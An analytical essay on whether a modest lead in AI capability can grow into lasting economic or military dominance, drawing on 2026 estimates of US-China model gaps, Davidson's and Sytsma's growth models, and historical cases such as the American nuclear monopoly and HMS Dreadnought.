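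Copying methods is often quick. Academics came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release while knowing only its broad design. On one measure of accuracy, their version scored 80% against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. But the follower must work out which methods matter and then train a model. If training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. The leader can also copy the follower.

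Training on a leader's outputs, known as distillation, gives the follower a clearer advantage. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems, and a smaller model trained on its outputs scored 94.3%. A much smaller model trained the same way scored 83.9%, and on harder competition problems it scored 28.9%, compared with R1's 79.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also notes that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers have in mind and worse elsewhere.

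A has only three times B's computing power, so a several-fold saving could be enough for B to match A's current model, provided that B can obtain enough of that model's outputs and A cannot make the same saving.

B could also use A's model to build the next one. Suppose A develops three generations of AI, each helping to train the next, and then sells access to the third. B could use that model to help develop a fourth without having paid for the first two. A's AI would then speed up research at B as well as at A, and B might even take the lead after spending far less.

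The argument shows that A can't count on feedback to widen its lead if it sells its best AI researcher to everyone. It is a weaker case for B overtaking A, because A also has the third model, probably had it earlier, and can run three times as many experiments with it. For B to reach the fourth generation first, A would have to slow down, choose a worse approach, or use many of its chips for customers instead of research.

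### How the leader can protect its lead

A can keep its strongest models for its own researchers and sell weaker ones, or narrow products that are of little use for AI research. It can also limit how much customers use a model, because AI research at scale needs a lot of computing power. Hiding the model's reasoning leaves rivals with less to train on. Contracts can forbid customers to build competing models, but this is hard to enforce when a rival can use other people's accounts. None of these measures helps if someone steals the weights.

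Hoarding also costs money, because A gives up sales that could pay for more chips. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could run on its investors' money for about five years, noting that DeepMind was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He also expected leaks to become only slightly more frequent when research sped up, because the same people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it was trying to control a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would have to protect a small group's work for a few years.

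If copying a model takes a fixed time, faster progress makes copying less useful. Suppose B needs three months to steal a model and put it to work. At a four-month doubling time, A's newest model is then 1.7 times ahead of the stolen one. At a one-month doubling time, it is eight times ahead. But if research alone can't put A more than three times ahead, B would be at most 1.6 months behind at the faster pace without stealing anything. Theft would then be too slow to help B, but A's lead would still be short.

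In his correction, Kokotajlo agreed that secrets could be easier to keep in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid growth. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads measured in time.

### The gaps measured in 2026

Estimates of real leads depend on which models and tests the researchers compare. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three months. The four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models gain about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so converting the 8 points into time at that rate gives a lag of nearly seven months on the same index.

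Tests that developers can see in advance also make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 sets of tests, puts the lag of open models at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model first matching it. It was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Some of the private tests were partly exposed to closed developers, which may exaggerate the gap, but its authors suspect that the gap on real work is larger still.

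Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the estimates for China are similar. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of six months. In May, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

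A gap of a few percentage points in test scores can look small but represent months of progress, especially on tests where all the best models score close to 100%. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of mathematics problems on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but it scored 42% on CAISI's private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses an earlier fall in the gap, from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, as evidence that no lead in AI lasts.

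A single strong release can also change how large the lead appears. Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the best American models in a test of website programming. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published. By late November, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article said the future gap could be nine months, because the United States had restricted the renting of advanced chips and American developers had made distillation harder.

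### Why a large advantage in computing power gives a short lead

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but its models are only about six and a half months ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Diminishing returns to computing power partly explain why the lead isn't larger. If more chips and better algorithms together increase the effective computing power behind the best models tenfold a year, a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of about 14 months, and A's threefold advantage gives about six.

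Copying can explain much of the remaining difference. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. Chinese developers benefit from things such as distillation, published research, stolen secrets and specialised training data. The estimate matches the 14 months calculated above partly by luck, since the tenfold growth rate is only illustrative and the national total includes chips that serve customers. But both calculations suggest that following closely roughly halves the lag. If the same were true of A and B, A's six-month lead would shrink to three months.

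Epoch AI expects the gap between the United States and China to narrow little over the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips. It also thinks AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap even if the ratio of the two countries' computing power stays the same.

It is unclear how many months would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the AI governance researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer. Taken literally, Kokotajlo's rule makes a lead of six and a half months equal to a 30-year lead in the industrial era if progress is about 55 times faster than it was then.

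But the lead would also have to last through that acceleration. If capability doubles every four months, the American lead over China in 2026 of six and a half months means that American models are about 3.1 times as capable as China's, which is close to A's lead over B. If capability began to double every month and that ratio stayed the same, the lead would shrink to about seven weeks. To stay six and a half months ahead at that pace, the United States would need models about 90 times as capable as China's.

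## Whether a modest economic lead can grow into dominance

The ceiling on developer A's research depends on how many chips A has, and A can buy more. If A's AI makes its home country's economy grow faster than B's, that country can pay for more data centres. A threefold advantage in computing power could then become tenfold and raise the ceiling, so a cap of three today would be a poor guide to the cap in ten years' time. The outcome depends largely on whether the gap between the two economies would widen or narrow.

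### How accelerating growth widens a ratio

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. For example, if both grow by 3% a year, each is 1.03^t times its original size after t years. That factor cancels in the ratio between them, so an economy that starts three times the size of its rival stays three times the size.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could make economic growth accelerate. Output has recently doubled about every 30 years. If AI could do all mental and physical work, a country could turn output into more workers, namely AI systems and robots. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists expect no significant acceleration.

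His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster. With k = 1 and starting sizes of 0.6 and 0.4, the two economies develop as follows.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
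|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15 | 1.1 | 93% |

If the leader initially grows by 3% a year, its share of combined output takes 30 years to rise from 60% to 86%, and only two more to reach 93%. By then the leader's output is growing fast enough to double in less than a year, while the follower's would take more than 12 years. Shortly afterwards the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it can apply only until some physical limit slows growth.

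How much a leader has to grow to become dominant depends heavily on the starting ratio. If country A begins with three times country B's output, A's output has to grow only fourfold before A produces 90% of their combined total. If A begins with 60% of the combined total, its output has to grow 16-fold, and if it begins with 50.5%, its output has to grow about 400-fold.

Davidson also explains the effect in terms of time. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. The argument therefore depends on the time lead staying fixed, which Kokotajlo came to doubt for AI projects. The lead will shrink if the follower learns from the leader.

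### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade among themselves, and their combined economy would start three times as large. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output for the argument to favour it.

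Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could raise its share to more than half through trade. Without trade its share would shrink towards zero, so it would bargain from a weak position, and an obvious compromise would be to split the gains so that everyone's share stays the same. He thinks a lead in AI could raise a country's share above half. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US a little over 70% of the total. The same rise would take China from about 20% to two-thirds.

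Britain's rise is weak evidence that a modest lead can grow into dominance. It took 400 years and left Britain with less than a tenth of world output, so Britain never came close to outgrowing everyone else combined. A bloc is a more direct route. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5% of world output. Because that majority is so narrow, they would have to stay united through roughly 400-fold growth to reach 90%, and they would lose the majority if even Australia left.

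No country or bloc can easily do without the others. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries, and the machines that print the finest patterns come from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but thinks a leader might do it anyway. In his example, every country's output falls to a third of its earlier level, so a leader that produced more than half of the total still does. He considers gradual decoupling more likely, and notes that losing a few weeks or months of growth may seem minor when output doubles every year or faster. The leader might not have to stop trading at all, because a credible threat to do so could get it better terms.

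This reply assumes that everyone suffers equally. If a leader with 60% of output lost two-thirds of its production and its rivals lost only half of theirs, their output would be equal. A supplier like ASML would also have bargaining power, because if it expected developer B to offer comparable AI within six months, it could refuse developer A's terms and wait.

### The diffusion of physical technology

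Followers can grow quickly because they do not have to invent everything themselves. Japan and South Korea started far behind the United States in 1945, but by 2022 they had reached about $47,000 of output per person, compared with $52,000 in the United States. China had reached about $19,000.

Know-how can also travel with a single person. Samuel Slater learned the trade in an English cotton mill and took his knowledge of spinning machinery to Rhode Island at the end of the eighteenth century. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) uses his case to show how leads can begin. Places that already have some of the capabilities needed for complex production acquire related ones faster, so they pull away from places that have none. The theory does not imply that such a lead is permanent.

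Secrecy is even harder for physical products than for AI models, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart, while a developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers. Davidson adds that much of the new technology might be built abroad. An American AI system could direct workers in existing German factories to make improved robots, which would then build the next generation there. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to work this way. If several of them competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the profit.

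The leader's government would have to block many such deals. Each sale benefits the American seller and the foreign buyer, but it also teaches the buyer's country something about the technology, which reduces the leader's future share of world output. The seller has no reason to care about that loss. Davidson thinks a democratic country would struggle to justify making itself and its friends poorer for the sake of dominance. He can imagine a small group that had seized power blocking the deals, or a bloc of democracies doing so to try to exclude authoritarian states. Existing controls on chip exports are a step toward the second.

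Copying could be too slow to help if only the leader had very capable AI, because human engineers would need about as long to understand a new robot as they do today, and would struggle to understand some designs at all. But if the follower's AI is nearly as good, it can speed up copying just as the leader's AI speeds up invention, and copying is usually easier because the engineers start with a working example. With a threefold lead in capability for A, B's AI would still be good enough to do this. To keep B from catching up, A's country would need to restrict trade as well as speed up research.

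### Precedent and permanence

People might also refuse to join a winning coalition if they foresee that some of its members could later exclude them. Suppose 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, and 51 of them agree to trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Afterwards, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25.

Davidson does not think this would reliably prevent it. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and members might use AI to make binding promises. Some might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A single country has an easier task because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

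The argument still needs several things to be true:

- Growth accelerates as economies get larger, until output doubles every couple of years or faster.
- One country or bloc has more than half of world output.
- It accepts lower output in the short term.
- It is united enough to stop its own firms from spreading the technology.
- Rivals do not use force to stop it, a possibility that Davidson deliberately leaves out.

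He concludes that the leading country in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it made this effort, but he doesn't know whether it would.

Even then, the lead might not last. Once technology reached its physical limits, the leader would stop growing and the others could catch up. The leader could prevent this by using its temporary advantage to claim new resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy than any on earth. If countries claimed energy in space in proportion to their output, a country with 90% of world output would get 90% of the energy and could keep that share indefinitely. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a much smaller lead might be enough. Davidson leaves open which is more likely.

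### A model of two rival blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models the contest in more detail for RAND. His model compares a leading bloc with a following bloc through three gaps:

- The technology gap compares the quality of their technology, including AI.
- The deployment gap compares how much AI labour each bloc has at work in its economy.
- The hardware gap compares their capacity to run AI systems.

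Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so parity is 0 and a threefold lead is about 1.1. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps, so a threefold lead in both gives a ninefold lead in income.

Once any initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the contest:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

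yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

λx is the technology gap's effect on its own growth. It is negative if diffusion closes the gap and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's AI research enough to outweigh diffusion. λz is the deployment gap's effect on its own growth. β measures how much a bloc learns by using AI widely, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The λ and β in Jones's growth model are unrelated.

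If both λx and λz are negative, each gap would close by itself. Together they can still grow, because a technology lead leads to more deployment and more deployment improves the technology. The gaps diverge if

βρ > λxλz

Suppose both decay rates are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the blocs diverge. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the blocs converge.

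If a leader starts three times ahead in both technology and deployment, and each gap grows by 10% a year (the diverging case), the threefold lead becomes ninefold in about seven years. If each gap instead shrinks by 5% a year (the converging case), the lead falls to about 1.7-fold in 14 years.

The country with the best AI may not be the one that uses it most. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and finds a stable American lead in output while AI mainly assists human workers. In the simulation, once AI systems work independently, their number matters more, and China gains ground if its AI workforce keeps growing quickly. A developer with worse models than its rival might therefore still belong to the country that benefits more from AI.

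### How a hardware shortage can protect the leader

A shortage of chips or electricity does not necessarily help the follower, even though it stops the leader from deploying AI everywhere. In Sytsma's model, a bloc that runs short of hardware can deploy only as much AI as its machines can run, so the leader's advantage in deployment then depends on its advantage in hardware.

But the leader also has more income with which to build hardware. New data centres let it deploy more AI, and wider use improves its technology and raises its income again. The follower faces the same shortage with less money. If investment responds quickly, this loop causes divergence when

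βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where μ (mu) measures how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap, and λh is the rate at which a hardware gap changes by itself.

With λx and λh both at −0.2 and β at 0.3, the leader pulls away if μ is 0.1, because the left side (0.03) is larger than the right side (0.02). If μ is 0.05, the left side (0.015) is smaller than the right side (0.03), so the blocs converge. The shortage therefore protects the leader only if the leader reinvests enough of its income.

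The highest μ that Sytsma considers is 0.1, which corresponds to spending about 10% of national output on AI infrastructure every year. He compares this to wartime mobilisation. Even then, the gaps in this example eventually grow by only about 3% a year, and at that rate a threefold lead takes 23 years to become ninefold. With plentiful hardware and a ρ of 0.3, the gaps would grow by 10% a year, so the hardware shortage slows the leader considerably.

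This loop is the most serious economic challenge to the sceptic's first premise. It can work even if better AI can never replace computing power in research, because the leader buys the extra computing power.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different parameters drawn at random, following each run for 20 years. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in technology, deployment and hardware. During the head start, each gap received an outside boost of between 0 and 1 a year, which then faded. A boost of 1 lasting two years gives about a sevenfold lead in that dimension. A's threefold lead would need a boost of 0.55 for two years, which is within the range tested.

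In half of the runs, investment was assumed to respond quickly to differences in productivity, and in the other half slowly. In every group, between 20% and 24% of runs converged, however long the head start. The share that reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years varied more.

| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
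| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The other runs diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. Divergence can therefore be small over a period that matters to a government.

A 100-fold gap is extreme by comparison. To open one from parity in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), an earlier comparison of economies with different kinds of AI, found growth advantages of 25 points or more by 2045 when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. Partial automation produced much smaller advantages.

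Of the 4,000 runs, 2,024 reached the 100-fold gap. In 1,942 of them, or 96%, technology was self-reinforcing, meaning λx was positive. The hardware loop drove 80 of the remaining 82, and the other two depended solely on the loop between deployment and learning, which usually ran into a hardware shortage before it could produce so large a gap. According to the author's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

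### Intervening at a fivefold gap

Sytsma then tested two policies to see whether the follower could still change the outcome once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower and its partners restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and make it harder for the leader to build infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", they use technical standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

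| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier generally worked better. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early enough. Where strong denial failed, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it.

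The policies did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because they were small. Even strong denial reduced λx by only 0.06, though λx could be as high as 0.5 in the model. Unless λx was already close to zero, that reduction was too small to turn self-reinforcing technology into technology that diffuses. A policy that disrupted research more severely might do much better, but the simulation did not test one. The much better results in the other runs come from only about 80 cases.

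### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew each uncertain parameter uniformly from its range. The range for λx was −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the draws were positive, or self-reinforcing. A positive λx guarantees divergence in this model because λz is always negative, which makes the product λxλz negative, and βρ can never be below it. This range alone would have made about 62% of the runs diverge, whatever the values of the other parameters.

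Roughly 2,500 of the simulation's 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing technology. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. A reader who gives self-reinforcing technology a one-in-ten chance, and accepts everything else in the model, would therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time, compared with 51% across all the simulation's runs. Sytsma says his results are not forecasts.

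The upper limit for λx has a weak basis. Sytsma started with software progress of about 1.4 a year in natural-log units, which means a doubling every six months. He assumed that automated research would quadruple this rate, an increase of three times the original rate. He also assumed that half of this progress would matter for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after diffusion. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or roughly 0.5. If only a tenth remained after diffusion, the limit would be about 0.2.

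The model also misapplies this number. The calculation gives a constant rate at which the leader's technology pulls ahead, but the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so the lead grows faster and faster. Starting from a threefold lead, a constant rate of 0.5 a year gives a lead of about 37-fold after five years, while a λx of 0.5 gives about 650,000-fold. The estimate supports only the smaller figure. Sytsma does note that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing without limit.

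It is hard to see whether a lead can keep growing when a model combines research feedback and diffusion in one parameter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates them in a model of AI competition. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose A gains three points a month, B gains one through its own research, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap stops growing at 20 points, because diffusion then gives B an extra two points a month, enough to match A's pace. A can keep widening the gap only if its monthly advantage keeps increasing.

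The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Both run from 0 to 1, so their average product is 0.25, while the product of the decay rates is at most about 0.11. Sytsma chose the wide ranges because there is no evidence on how strong these feedbacks would be.

The model's most important omission for a capped lead is any direct effect of hardware on research, so its technology can reinforce itself for 20 years without running short of chips for experiments. If computing power limits research, A's technology lead levels off instead, and λx cannot stay positive. For someone who accepts the ceiling, the relevant runs are the 82 that are not self-reinforcing, rather than the 1,942 that are.

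Those runs still show that a leader might become dominant by investing its extra income in hardware. But the model has only two blocs and no explicit trade in goods, so B cannot buy A's robots and copy them, and other countries cannot pool their economies with B's. It also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Where people remain essential, extra AI workers add less output, which weakens every feedback loop that depends on deployment. B's government would also have a median of 14.5 years to respond, far longer than the few months that separate A's models from B's.

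## From a technical lead to usable power

Better AI makes a country stronger only after someone has turned it into weapons, output or control over others. The time this takes is called the conversion time. As a rule of thumb, a temporary lead matters only if it lasts longer than the conversion time, because the leader can then finish converting its AI before the follower begins.

Suppose developer A's AI makes a new weapon possible, and developer B's AI reaches the same level six months later. Each government starts building as soon as it can, at the same steady pace. This illustrative table compares their forces on the day A's side finishes building its force.

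| Conversion time | B's force when A's is complete | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None, and B cannot start for another five months | Total |
| 6 months | None, but B is about to start | Total |
| 12 months | Half of A's | 2 to 1 |
| 3 years | Five-sixths of A's | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 years | 95% of A's | 1.05 to 1 |

A six-month lead therefore matters a lot for software that deploys in weeks and very little for warships or missiles that take years to build. A's country could still end up with a much larger force if it had more factories, but that advantage would come from its industry rather than from the lead.

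Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a Defense Department directive to integrate commercial AI models within thirty days of their public release. If the department met that deadline, a six-month lead would give American forces about five months with a model before B had an equal one. Dotterrer expects a shorter lead because methods spread in months or weeks, and he concludes that the side that fields AI fastest will have the advantage.

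Dotterrer points out that a model that works well in a Virginia data centre is useless to a ship or forward base with neither a connection nor a suitable computer. In the earlier example, where AI doubled the strength of a tenth of A's units, total strength rose by only 10%. Putting the same software in every unit would double total strength, but every unit would first need the computers, sensors and weapons that the software controls.

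### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, just over four years before the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That lead was much longer than any AI developer had in 2026, yet the United States did not dominate the world.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) gives official totals for each year, while NRDC, an American environmental group, gives higher ones in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*.

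| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Even these numbers overstate what was ready for use. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. According to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002), the armed forces also lacked teams to assemble them.

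The ability to deliver atomic bombs was also limited. Until 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers modified to carry them. These B-29s were propeller aircraft, slower than the jet fighters then entering service, and they needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet cities.

American Diplomacy puts the number of bombs thought necessary to defeat the Soviet Union at about 400. In both lists, the American stockpile first passes 400 in 1951. By that standard, the conversion time was about six years, two years longer than the monopoly. The requirement was uncertain, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought an earlier estimate by air force planners was excessive. But even if 200 bombs had been enough, the United States did not have that many until around the time its monopoly ended.

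A greater effort could have shortened the conversion. The United States built 7 bombs in 1946 and 4 in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. If it had built bombs at the 1949 rate from the start of 1946, it would have passed 400 in the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet test. But it probably couldn't have built them that fast so early. Technical problems threatened to close part of the Hanford plant, which made the plutonium, and the designs that used scarce material more efficiently came from tests in 1948.

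Some people argued for using the monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in early 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the Western powers to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and was prepared to threaten war if it refused. Their reasoning applies to any temporary lead: if a conflict is coming anyway, the leader is better off fighting it before the follower catches up.

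This argument works only if the leader knows how much time it has. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A president who had planned to act in 1951 or 1952 would have faced a rival that already had the bomb.

Turning a technical lead into usable power also requires a weapon that can decide a war. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (May 1949), Harmon, Rice and colleagues advised the Joint Chiefs of Staff that a planned air offensive against 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by an estimated 30 to 40%. But they did not expect it to bring about surrender by itself or critically weaken the Soviet leadership's hold on the population, and they thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have advanced into western Europe, where there was little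 to stop it.

The US nuclear monopoly did not reliably deter even lesser challenges, such as the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that began in June 1948. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and he might well have done so even with a larger stockpile. The case therefore cannot separate American inability from unwillingness, but the small stockpile and the Harmon committee's findings suggest that a quick victory was not feasible.

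The American advantage in usable weapons grew after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, describes how the Soviet test increased pressure for a far more powerful bomb, which Truman approved for development in January 1950. So a follower that has matched the leader's technology may remain much weaker for years if it needs time to build.

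The US nuclear monopoly is a good precedent for AI that helps to design weapons, but a poor one for AI that is itself the weapon. Each bomb needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a developer can copy a finished AI model almost instantly and is then limited by the number of chips available to run it.

### HMS *Dreadnought*

Britain's Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906, only 14 months after construction began. It was faster than existing battleships and carried ten heavy guns instead of the usual four. As Ding and Dafoe explain, electrical communications and range finders let one control centre direct the heavy guns together, so the ship could shoot accurately from much further away. Navies soon called all earlier battleships "pre-dreadnoughts".

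Germany commissioned SMS *Nassau*, its first equivalent of *Dreadnought*, in October 1909, and the United States followed with USS *Michigan* in January 1910. Britain was almost three years ahead of its main rival. But for more than two of those years *Dreadnought* was the only battleship of its type in service, because Britain needed time to build more. When *Nassau* joined the German fleet, Britain had four such battleships and three battlecruisers, faster ships with heavy guns and thinner armour.

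One dreadnought could not destroy the German navy, which could stay in port or fight with many older ships at once. The new design also reduced the value of Britain's own older battleships, of which it had far more than anyone else. To stay ahead, Britain had to build more dreadnoughts than Germany. It did, but when war began in 1914 it had only about three for every two of Germany's.

Britain was first mainly because its shipyards were faster, and its lead did not depend on a secret either. Congress had authorised two similar ships, the *Michigan* and its sister, in March 1905, seven months before British workers began building *Dreadnought*, but the Americans took until 1910 to put one to sea.

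A would face the same problem with a weapon that its AI designed. If A's government could build only one before B's government started building, the weapon, unlike *Dreadnought*, would have to be good enough to decide the war by itself.

### Why invention may matter less than adoption

*Dreadnought* fits the broader thesis of Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, that being first to invent is a poor predictor of which country ends up ahead. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries often credited with making the United States the leading economy. For general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy, Ding thinks the deciding factor is how quickly a country spreads them through its firms and trains people to use them.

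Ding and Dafoe apply this to military power and use electricity as their main case. Inventors produced a practical dynamo in 1871, but electricity did not greatly raise American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Replacing a factory's central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and reorganised their factories to suit the new arrangement.

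Armed forces were similarly slow to adopt new technology. The physicist Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The British navy introduced electrically fired guns in the early 1870s, but only about half of its battle fleet had central firing control by 1914.

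People also guessed wrongly about how electricity would change war. It did so through communications, searchlights, the control of guns and, above all, production, rather than through the rays that many around 1900 expected could destroy whole armies. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges partly to cheap and plentiful power.

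Russian forces pioneered electronic warfare by jamming Japanese radio in 1904, but this one impressive application did not give Russia the engineers and factories it needed to make full use of electricity. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

Submarines spread much faster than electricity. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them by 1913. Ding and Dafoe chose submarines for comparison because they were at least as disruptive as electricity but had few civilian uses.

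Both patterns count against A. If its advantage is a specific weapon, B can probably copy it within years. If its advantage is general, the armed forces may need decades to absorb it, and a six-month lead will matter much less than the quality of the two countries' industries and institutions. However, the evidence for long delays comes mainly from electricity, which could not help generals reorganise their armies or teach engineers how to use it, as AI might.

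### Which delays AI could remove

People who expect a fast transition reply that AI can do much of the work needed to adopt it. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, those who favour racing usually reason that large numbers of AI systems will speed up technological and economic progress, and that the resulting superiority will turn into military superiority. Weapons design might then take weeks instead of years. AI could also plan the production of new weapons, write the software that connects them to old ones and train people to use them.

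The gain depends on which stages remain slow. Suppose a weapon normally takes five years to design, three to produce and two to introduce into the forces. If AI made design ten times faster and introduction four times faster, those stages would each take half a year. If it made production only 1.5 times faster, production would still take two years. The total would fall from ten years to three, which is still six times as long as a six-month lead.

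The physical steps include:

- mining and refining materials, or enriching uranium for a nuclear weapon
- building factories, machine tools and power supplies
- making the parts and assembling the weapons
- testing prototypes under real conditions
- moving the finished weapons into position and supplying them.

AI can plan all of these better and may eventually run them with robots. Davidson, in his Forethought essay, estimates that after AI matches human abilities, the stock of factories, machines and other physical capital could double in about a year. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but A's country would still add only about 41% to its stock in six months. If the stock doubled every month instead, it would grow 64-fold in that time. So a short lead could become decisive in physical weapons if AI first got industry doubling nearly every month.

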